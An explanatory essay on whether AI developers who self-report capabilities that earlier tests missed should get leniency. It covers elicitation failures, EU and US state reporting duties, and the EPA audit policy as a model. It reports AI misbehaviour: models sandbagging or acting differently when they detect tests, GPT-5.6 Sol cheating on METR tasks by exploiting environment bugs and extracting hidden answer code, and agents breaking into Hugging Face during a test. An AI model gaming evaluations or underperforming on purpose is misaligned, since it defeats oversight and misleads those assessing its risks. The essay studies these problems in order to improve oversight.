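# Leniency for AI developers who self-report capabilities their earlier tests missed

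## How can a developer's tests miss what a model can do?

Leniency for self-reporting means reducing or waiving a penalty for an offender that comes forward before the authorities find the violation. In the United States, companies that disclose pollution or corporate crime can receive it, as can pilots who report their own safety errors. The question is newer for AI developers. Some laws and company policies now impose extra duties when a model has certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. A developer might test its model before release, conclude that it falls short of that level, and sell it without the extra precautions, then learn months later that the model had the ability all along. Telling the regulator would mean handing over evidence against itself, but keeping quiet would leave a dangerous product on the market without the safeguards it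 needs.

Tests of AI models go wrong easily, and how much sympathy a developer deserves depends a good deal on how its tests went wrong.

### Thresholds, tests and elicitation

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a law or safety policy imposes extra duties on a model's developer. Companies wrote the first ones for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies, nine of which define such thresholds. The thresholds usually concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises strong safeguards before it releases a model at that level, and also during development for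 models at the next level, "Critical". Legislators have since adopted the idea, for example in California's Senate Bill 53.

In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later assessment of two sibling models, which concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The result for Sol is a below-threshold finding, which is a developer's conclusion from its tests that a model has not reached a capability threshold.

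Developers can't test most of these abilities directly, since that would mean letting a novice build the weapon. They use stand-ins such as exam questions on hazardous chemistry, trials of how much a model helps novices, and simulated company networks for the model to break into. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A serious effort resembles the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where testers use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available software around it.

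Even then, a genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that the model did not do it in this set-up. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, likewise stressed that its results show minimum capabilities and added that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, states that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

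Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, for instance when the test questions were in its training data, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. So a developer has to use judgement as well as scores, and it can require proof either that a dangerous capability is present or that it is absent. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased, and it treated that uncertainty as sufficient reason to disclose. A developer that waits for proof that a capability is present will conclude more often that its models are below the threshold, and more of those conclusions will be wrong.

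### How an ability slips through

The simplest way to miss an ability is to test a model that refuses to use it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who counts each refusal as a failure measures that training instead of the ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) showed this in four models that are now old. On questions about hazardous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with under 15%. The second test alone would have put o1 in the same group as Claude and Gemini, although o1 knew much more chemistry than either. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, can still use that knowledge.

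A developer may also underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen model if it doesn't fine-tune a copy, that is, train it a little further so that it stops refusing or gets better at the task being tested. Weak prompts and missing tools can have the same effect. A model that cannot run code or search the web during a test may fail at something it would manage easily with both. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR result that, on certain multi-step tasks, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities made more difference than the model version.

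Tests can also miss a capability because they include too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra twelve runs at its hardest simulated network, and the model succeeded in all of them. Twelve runs would all fail about 28% of the time if a model succeeds on one try in ten, and about 78% of the time if it succeeds on one in fifty. Reducing the 78% to 5% takes roughly 150 runs. At AISI's median cost of $168 per run, that is about $25,000 in model fees, which is not much for a large developer. Building a good test probably costs more, since AISI spent five months on this one. At the one-in-fifty success rate, an attacker who can afford a thousand tries should expect about twenty successes.

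Scoring and task selection also introduce errors. METR (2026) re-measured older models in January with an improved set of tasks. Its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the change may come from the new tasks rather than from correcting earlier errors. A test can also be too easy or too short to separate strong models. METR's next update, in November, added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

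A model may also detect a test and do worse on it than it could, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*. It is unclear how often this happens with dangerous abilities. The best recent numbers concern conduct. In an OpenAI study covered by Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six models respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. These results tell us little about hidden skill, but they do suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose can change the result a lot, and in a direction the testers did not expect.

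Finally, people keep inventing better ways to draw out a model's capabilities after its release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of elicitation techniques had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it could not measure the improvement itself.

### Two measurements from 2026

Two results from 2026 illustrate how large these effects can be. Neither test measures a dangerous ability, but in both, the main figures come from testers outside the company that built the model.

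ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes the low score largely to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the game went on. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long histories, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

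When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the reasoning and condenses long conversations. Those two scores came at different levels of reasoning effort. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at low effort they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The best score with the second harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard score.

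ARC Prize does not regard either score as a mistake. The Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the other harness measures how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it. The second measurement is much more relevant to a capability threshold, because a capable attacker will use whatever works. If a rule had set the threshold at 80%, the same model would have scored above it on one harness and below it on the other on the same day.

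OpenAI investigated the July score because it was embarrassingly low. But a low score on a bioweapons test is good news for a developer that wants to release its model, so the developer has less reason to check the harness.

The other result comes from METR, which measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the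 write-up, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions in response. In its June 2026 summary, METR (2026) gives three estimates from the same data.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

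The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the data do not settle the matter. METR considers none of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend. That may well be right, but it rests on judgement because the main test did not give a robust result. The standard rule isn't obviously the cautious one, either, since a model that extracts hidden source code fails the assigned coding task but arguably shows a capability that a cybersecurity tester would want to know about.

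### Honest, careless and feigned misses

A missed capability is an ability the model had when the developer tested it, but that only later work revealed. If the model gained the ability through a later update, the earlier tests did not miss it.

In an *honest miss*, the developer uses the best elicitation methods known at the time and keeps a record of what it did, and a newer method or a rare success later reveals the ability. In a *careless miss*, the developer had the means to find the ability but did not use them. For example, it may have tested only the version of the model that refuses, or left out tools that its own customers have. In a *feigned miss*, people at the company had already seen the ability, but the company sold the model as below-threshold and now reports a "discovery". The ability was never actually missed, but the notice to the regulator could be worded exactly like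 an honest one.

From outside, all of these look the same, with a low result followed by a higher one. Telling them apart requires the developer's records of such things as which version it tested, how many attempts it made, and what its engineers wrote to each other and when.

Telling an honest miss from a careless one also requires a standard of care, and people have begun to write one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they give reasons to think their elicitation matches what real attackers would try. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scores 50% on that item because it lists the right techniques but offers no evidence that they are enough.

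The standard for adequate testing changes over time, which can make it hard to judge whether a missed capability was excusable. Since OpenAI's post of July 2026, a tester has little excuse for discarding a model's reasoning between steps and then reporting that the model can't plan a long task. An outside tester who did this a year earlier might have had an excuse. OpenAI would have had less of one even then, because settings that keep the reasoning were standard in its own products and it admits that it had made mistakes with generic harnesses before.

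### Model M

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of 2 billion euros tested its Model M for biological-weapons assistance before release and recorded a result below the threshold. Because of that result, it has sold the model for six months without the safeguards that apply above the threshold. One of its engineers, working on something unrelated, then connects Model M to a better harness and sees it finish long, harmless laboratory-planning problems of a kind it failed in the original tests. She suspects that the biology scores would rise too, but she has not run those tests with the new harness.

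Nobody at the company knows yet whether Model M crosses the threshold. Finding out would take a version of the model that does not refuse, biologists to grade its answers and a few hundred attempts. The results might be reassuring, or they might leave the company with a violation to report and a possible fine. A miss would probably count as honest if the better harness is new, and as careless if a competent tester would have used it six months ago. If managers read the engineer's note, decide against testing and "discover" the problem a year later, the miss will be close to feigned.

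## What could a developer be punished for when it reports a miss?

A developer can be punished for careless testing, missing safeguards, a late notice, or a false statement about what the model could do, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on advanced models make it an offence simply to have missed a capability. A self-report can give an authority dated evidence of all four. The risk to a developer depends on where it sells the model, because the European fines are far larger and the American duties mostly begin only after someone is hurt.

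### Europe's two-week notice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". These developers must test their models with state-of-the-art tools, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's Q&A.

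According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page as of July 2026, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the capability condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

That last phrase works well for computing power, because the Commission expects a developer to estimate the total before a large training run begins, so the developer knows in advance that it will cross the threshold. The phrase is much harder to apply to an ability discovered late, because it concerns knowledge that a model *will* meet the condition. If the model already meets it, then on a literal reading the two weeks began on the day it first did, and a developer could be late before it knew there was anything to notify. The Article also doesn't specify whether the knowledge that counts is an engineer's, the safety team's or the board's. A sensible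 regulator would probably count the two weeks from when the company had solid test results, but the text doesn't guarantee this.

In practice the problem should be rare, because the Commission relies almost entirely on computing power. It does not expect developers to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 operations unless it has designated them. The developer of a model above that threshold should already have notified it during training, and does not have to do so again after discovering that the model is also good at virology.

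The exception is a developer that persuaded the Commission to exclude its model from the class. Along with its notice, a developer may submit evidence that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the evidence came from weak tests, the Commission would have released the model from its safety duties by mistake, and a self-report would put both the exemption and the original evidence in question. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, so outside discovery can lead to the same result.

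Developers set thresholds like Model M's themselves, in the safety frameworks that the EU's Code of Practice and the state laws require them to write. Nothing described above involves such a threshold, and Article 52 sets none for biological-weapons assistance.

### When new evidence undermines a risk assessment

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Signatories define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier needs, and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

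A signatory must update that report once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. One of the Code's examples, which closely fits a missed capability, is developments that materially improve the state of the art in testing, or that suggest for other reasons that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. The signatory must then also redo its full risk assessment, except for the parts that still hold. So the Code imposes a duty to test as well as a duty to report, and the duty to test begins once there are reasonable grounds, well before there is proof.

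The timing is loose, though. The signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update after it becomes aware of the grounds. The firm deadline applies only once the update is "confirmed", meaning it has the approvals the company's own governance requires. The AI Office must then have the new report within five business days. A developer could suspect a problem in January, test until March, argue internally until May, and still meet that deadline. The dispute would then be over whether January to May was reasonable. These provisions don't require the developer to tell the AI Office about its doubts in January.

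The Code also requires a routine update every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market, but waives it if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed since the last report. Because the model had the missed capability all along, a developer's lawyer could argue that only the company's knowledge of the model has changed. That reading would not remove the separate duty to update when new evidence appears, but it might let a developer skip the scheduled update, when it would have had to look for such evidence.

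Signatories must also retain a detailed description of their evaluations, results and testing strategies for at least ten years after release, and keep track of their key decisions. These records matter if anyone later asks what kind of miss it was.

In one recital, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This gives a developer only limited reassurance, because a missed capability that nobody has exploited is not a serious incident, and the recital doesn't provide for smaller fines.

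### The fine, and who gets credit for coming forward

According to its *Article 101* page, the European Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above 500 million euros. The Commission has enforced the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. For the year before that, it had promised to treat Code signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, a sort of general leniency that has now expired.

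A fine requires the Commission to find that the developer infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. This matters a great deal for missed capabilities:

- An honest miss should cost nothing, since it is hard to see what the developer did negligently.
- A careless miss is negligent more or less by definition. The infringement would be the failure to test with state-of-the-art tools, or to reduce risks that proper tests would have found.
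- In a feigned miss the developer knew about the ability, so the infringement is intentional.

The category can also change over time. If a developer honestly misses an ability in June, learns of it in December, and keeps selling the model without safeguards, it is infringing knowingly from December on. The existing rule therefore gives a developer that knows of an ability a good reason to act quickly. Unfortunately, it also gives a developer that only suspects one a reason not to find out, though that reason is weakened by the chance that the Commission will call the avoidance itself negligent.

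The Act requires regulators to consider self-reporting when they fine some companies, but not when they fine developers of general-purpose models. Article 99 covers fines that national authorities impose on other businesses, such as a company that sells AI software for screening job applicants. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, the authority must consider how it learned of the infringement, and in particular whether the company "notified the infringement". Article 101, which covers developers of general-purpose models, does not list this factor. It requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice or during enforcement.

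So a firm with a faulty recruitment tool can cite a provision of the Act when it asks for credit, but the developer of a frontier model can't. It seems more likely that self-notification is missing because Article 101's list of factors is short than because legislators deliberately left it out for the most powerful models. Article 101 also lacks the Article 99 factor for steps taken to repair the damage, and it would be odd to conclude that the Commission must ignore those steps.

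The Commission's record in competition law supports the more mundane explanation. The EU regulation on cartel fines likewise requires the Commission to consider gravity and duration and doesn't mention confession, yet the Commission created a leniency programme for cartels by publishing a notice. It could presumably do something similar here. Until it does, a developer that reports itself can hope for a lower fine but can't calculate the amount in advance. It can make one fairly solid argument for a reduction, that an early report shortens the infringement and duration is one of the listed factors.

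Even a friendly Commission doesn't have the last word. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on review.

### American state laws wait for harm

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

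- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- harm occurs from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results
- the model uses deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

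*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, her office said it set a 72-hour reporting deadline and maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

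| Where | What the developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU (Code of Practice) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU (Code of Practice) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU (Code of Practice) | A death | 10 days |
| EU (Code of Practice) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
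| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

A missed capability that has harmed nobody does not fit any row of this table. Arnold and Llerena reached a similar conclusion about a more serious case, the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test. Three of the four state categories require a kind of harm that did not occur. The fourth might apply, but each of its conditions was debatable, and they thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to establish. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report the incident. If a real attack on another company can fall outside these laws, a lab's discovery that its model knows more biology than the lab had thought almost certainly does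 too.

One exception is that a developer might have to report a miss if its model recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose. That could count as deception against the developer, and an ordinary biology exam is not "designed to elicit" sandbagging. A prosecutor would still have to argue that a capability test is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", which seems plausible, and that the model really deceived anyone, which is very hard to prove. But it would be strange if a developer had to report a miss caused by its model and not one caused by its testers.

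Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn little from reports of mass casualties. They would have developers report what is likely to change the authorities' understanding of the risks, including unexpected signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity. A capability that earlier tests missed would be close to a model example of what they want reported.

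### Reporting without testing

SB 53 covers missed capabilities indirectly. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses capability thresholds, and must comply with it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

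The word "any" weakens the requirement, since a developer with no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or do it badly. A careful developer then has more to disclose than a careless one. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. One remedy they propose is to let companies submit anonymous, combined reports, so that governments get the information without punishing the companies that looked for it.

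This argument is about incentives, and its proponents don't cite a company that dropped a test for this reason. The closest evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy. He said the policy's older version, which could have forced a costly slowdown, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports this, along with Karnofsky's view that Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky was describing a voluntary policy, but a legal duty with real costs attached would presumably create the same pressure.

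SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework, so it can't skip tests it has promised to run, but the developer decides what to promise. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, notes that Anthropic published a separate and thinner framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, while the law did not cover its more detailed policy.

Even a clear promise leaves room for dispute. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told Gallagher's group that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. The group suspects the mode was a new model. If Google's first answer was accurate,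 the case looks a lot like Model M, because the same model does far better in a new set-up and the company has to decide whether its old safety results still count.

The penalty is unlikely to determine whether a developer reports a miss. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's revenue, then reportedly near $20 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The analysis's description of the penalty mentions only severity, not a discount for self-reporting, though a discount on so small a maximum would be worth little.

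### False statements and private lawsuits

A miss can also mean that an earlier public statement was false. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest finding that a model was below a capability threshold should qualify, though a careless one might fail the reasonableness test. A developer that repeats the finding after learning it was wrong loses the exemption.

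In Europe, Article 101 separately allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, again if the developer was at fault. A company that pretends to have just discovered a capability it already knew about therefore risks a second infringement besides the one it is trying to excuse. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime.

A regulator's leniency does not prevent private lawsuits. If someone uses the model to cause harm, the victims can sue the developer under negligence or product liability law. The self-report may help them, because it shows that the company knew about the capability by a certain date. California exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law, so journalists and competitors can't get them through records requests, but a court can still order a company to hand over its own documents. The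 risk from lawsuits is small while no harm has occurred, but for a dangerous biological capability it could exceed any fine in this section.

### What Model M's developer owes

Suppose Model M went on sale in June 2026, its training took more than 10^26 operations, and its developer signed the Code and notified the Commission during training. It is now December, and the engineer has just written her note about the better harness.

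The developer owes no new notice under Article 52. Under the Code, the company should repeat the biology assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe the first one was materially inaccurate. Her note seems to provide those grounds, because the original tests included the same kind of long planning problem, which the model failed then and solves now. This seems sufficient even though the managers could object that planning harmless laboratory work is not weapon-making and that nobody has tested the dangerous part. The company should finish the new assessment within a reasonable time, which is probably weeks, since the biology tests need only some expert graders and a few hundred attempts. It should then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. The six-month update is also due about now, unless the company relies on the waiver.

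If the new tests put Model M above the threshold, the company must also add the safeguards its own framework requires for that tier, and each month it sells the model without them adds to the infringement. In California, the company has no incident to report, but it must still follow its published framework and stop repeating the old result. New York's act isn't yet in force, and once it is, Model M still won't count as an incident unless something happens.

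The engineer could also report the miss herself. SB 53 protects employees who take these concerns to the state's Attorney General, but only if they are "covered", which broadly means their job is to assess or manage such risks. She was working on something unrelated, so she may not qualify. The Code's commitment against retaliation covers anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

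The maximum European fine is 3% of the company's 2 billion euros in turnover, or 60 million euros. If the miss was honest and the company acts on the note, the fine should be zero. The maximum is the same whether the miss was careless or the managers bury the note and claim to discover the problem next December. The Commission would presumably fine the company more for burying the note, but Article 101 has no scale that would let the managers work out how much they save by reporting now.

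## How does the US environmental audit policy reward companies that report themselves?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days, fixes it and meets six other conditions. A company that found the violation without a regular system of checks still gets 75% off that part. In both cases, EPA can take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. A polluter can therefore estimate its discount before deciding whether to report, which the developer of a frontier AI model in Europe can't do.

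EPA adopted the policy in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. *EPA's New Enforcement Policy* (Banks 1996) describes the earlier policies as vague. From 1984, EPA's enforcement staff could reduce fines modestly for good behaviour. Under the hazardous waste rules, even an exemplary effort ordinarily earned no more than 25% off the punitive part of a fine. In 1986 EPA encouraged companies to audit themselves but would not promise anything in return. Companies told EPA that this discouraged them from looking for violations, much as Arnold and Llerena argue that some AI reporting duties do. By the time Banks wrote, fourteen states had passed laws that kept audits confidential, waived penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or did both. EPA opposed those laws because they hide evidence of wrongdoing and prevent states from punishing serious violations, and it offered companies a predictable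 reduction in fines instead.

### What the discount covers

A fine from EPA generally has two parts. The economic benefit component takes back what the violator gained by not complying. The gravity component is the punishment, and it reflects how serious the violation was. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the current version of the policy, reduces only the gravity component. EPA gives two reasons for keeping the right to collect the economic benefit. Companies need a reason to comply on time, just as taxpayers expect to pay interest when they are late. And a company that puts off buying pollution controls shouldn't be able to undercut competitors that bought theirs on time.

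Suppose a factory installs a $500,000 filter two years late, and running the filter would have cost $30,000 a year. If the company can earn 8% a year on its money, the delay was worth 500,000 × (1.08² − 1), or about $83,000. The running costs it avoided add $60,000, so the economic benefit is about $143,000, ignoring tax. Suppose also that EPA would set the gravity component at $400,000. (All these figures are invented.)

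| What the company managed | Gravity component | Economic benefit component | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine conditions | $0 | $143,000 | $143,000 |
| All except systematic discovery | $100,000 | $143,000 | $243,000 |
| Missed any other condition | $400,000 | $143,000 | $543,000 |

So a self-report that meets every condition takes about 74% off the whole fine, and reporting a violation found by chance takes off about 55%. The discount is larger when the company gained little from the violation. EPA can waive the part of the fine that recovers the company's economic benefit if that benefit is insignificant, so a company that forgot to file a form may pay nothing. A company in the bottom row might pay a little less than the table shows, because EPA's ordinary penalty rules can give some credit for good faith.

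EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets every condition other than systematic discovery, as long as the company acted in good faith and its managers did not conceal or condone the violation. EPA can still recommend charges against individuals, and the Justice Department ultimately decides whom to prosecute.

The audit policy is guidance for settlements. EPA reserves the right to depart from it, and a company can't enforce it in court.

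### The nine conditions

*Systematic discovery* means the company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. The audit must be regular, documented and objective. Banks takes "objective" to mean that the auditors are independent of the people they audit, which would rule out a check by staff who report to the plant manager. A compliance management system is a set of standing arrangements for preventing and catching violations, such as written procedures, a named person in charge and incentives for employees to comply. EPA reserves the full discount for companies with such arrangements because its resources are limited and it needs companies to check themselves.

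*Voluntary discovery* excludes anything the company found through monitoring that the law required. If a mandatory smokestack monitor records too much pollution, the factory gets no discount. The same goes for violations found in an audit that a settlement required. EPA presumably doesn't want to reward a search that would have happened anyway. The condition applies only to how the company found the violation, so a company that was legally obliged to report it can still qualify.

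*Prompt disclosure* means a written report within 21 days, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline. The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. The test is what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, so a manager's personal doubts don't postpone the deadline. Under EPA's guidance on the policy (EPA, 2021), a company can report that a violation "may have" occurred without admitting to one. EPA wants early reports so that it can respond to a danger in time, and it treats speed as evidence of good faith.

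*Independent discovery* requires the company to find and report the violation before the government or a third party does. A report comes too late if an inspection has begun, a citizens' group has complained, a whistleblower has gone to the authorities, or a regulator was about to find the violation anyway. EPA wants companies to look for violations without waiting for signs of trouble. It can make an exception for a company that reported in good faith without knowing that a civil investigation was under way.

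The company must then fix the violation and repair any harm (*correction and remediation*), normally within 60 days of discovery, and certify the correction in writing. It must also agree in writing to *prevent recurrence*, for example by improving its audits.

The bar on *repeat violations* excludes a company that committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within the past three years, or whose violation is part of a pattern across several facilities within the past five years. Without this bar, a company could break the same rule repeatedly and get the discount each time. An earlier violation counts even if EPA waived the penalty for it. The bar on patterns across facilities matters little in practice, since EPA applied it in less than 1% of cases between 1995 and 2020.

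*Excluded violations* are those that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and breaches of an existing order or settlement. EPA considers the first two kinds too serious for leniency. If a company could break a settlement without penalty, it would have little reason to honour it.

Finally, *cooperation* requires the company to give EPA the information it needs to check the other conditions, and not to hide or destroy evidence. EPA says it will not routinely ask for audit reports to start investigations, but it can ask for one when it has no other way to judge a claim.

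EPA has rarely used the exclusion for serious harm. According to its 2021 guidance, companies reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020, and EPA refused a discount because of serious harm or endangerment fewer than a dozen times. One refusal followed a release that forced the surrounding community to evacuate, and another followed an employee's death.

This probably reflects what companies reported more than EPA's generosity. In an overview of the programme, EPA (2021) states that more than half of the violations concerned reporting duties under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell authorities about the hazardous chemicals they hold. Filing a form late seldom endangers a town, and when a company does cause a disaster, outsiders usually notice before it can report itself.

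### Reporting through the portal

Since December 2015, companies have had to report civil violations through a website called eDisclosure, unless they are new owners of a facility. EPA built it because it could not keep up with the number of reports. EPA sorts them into two categories:

- If the violation concerns hazardous-chemical paperwork and the company certifies that it met all the conditions, the system automatically sends a notice that the matter is closed with no penalty. EPA spot-checks these cases. Reports of actual chemical releases don't qualify, and nor do violations with a significant economic benefit.
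- For almost everything else, the system sends only an acknowledgement. EPA screens the report for signs of crime or imminent danger, and decides whether the company deserves a discount if it ever considers enforcement.

The second kind of report gives a company much less certainty, because the company has given EPA a dated account of its own violation and gotten only a receipt back. In practice the receipt may be enough, since EPA concentrates on the worst cases, but the companies with the most serious problems don't get a quick answer.

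Companies also can't claim commercial confidentiality on the website, so they must remove trade secrets from their reports. If a report arrives after 21 days, the system automatically declares it ineligible, though EPA may later count it as evidence of good faith. EPA received between 499 and 622 reports a year through the website from 2016 to 2020.

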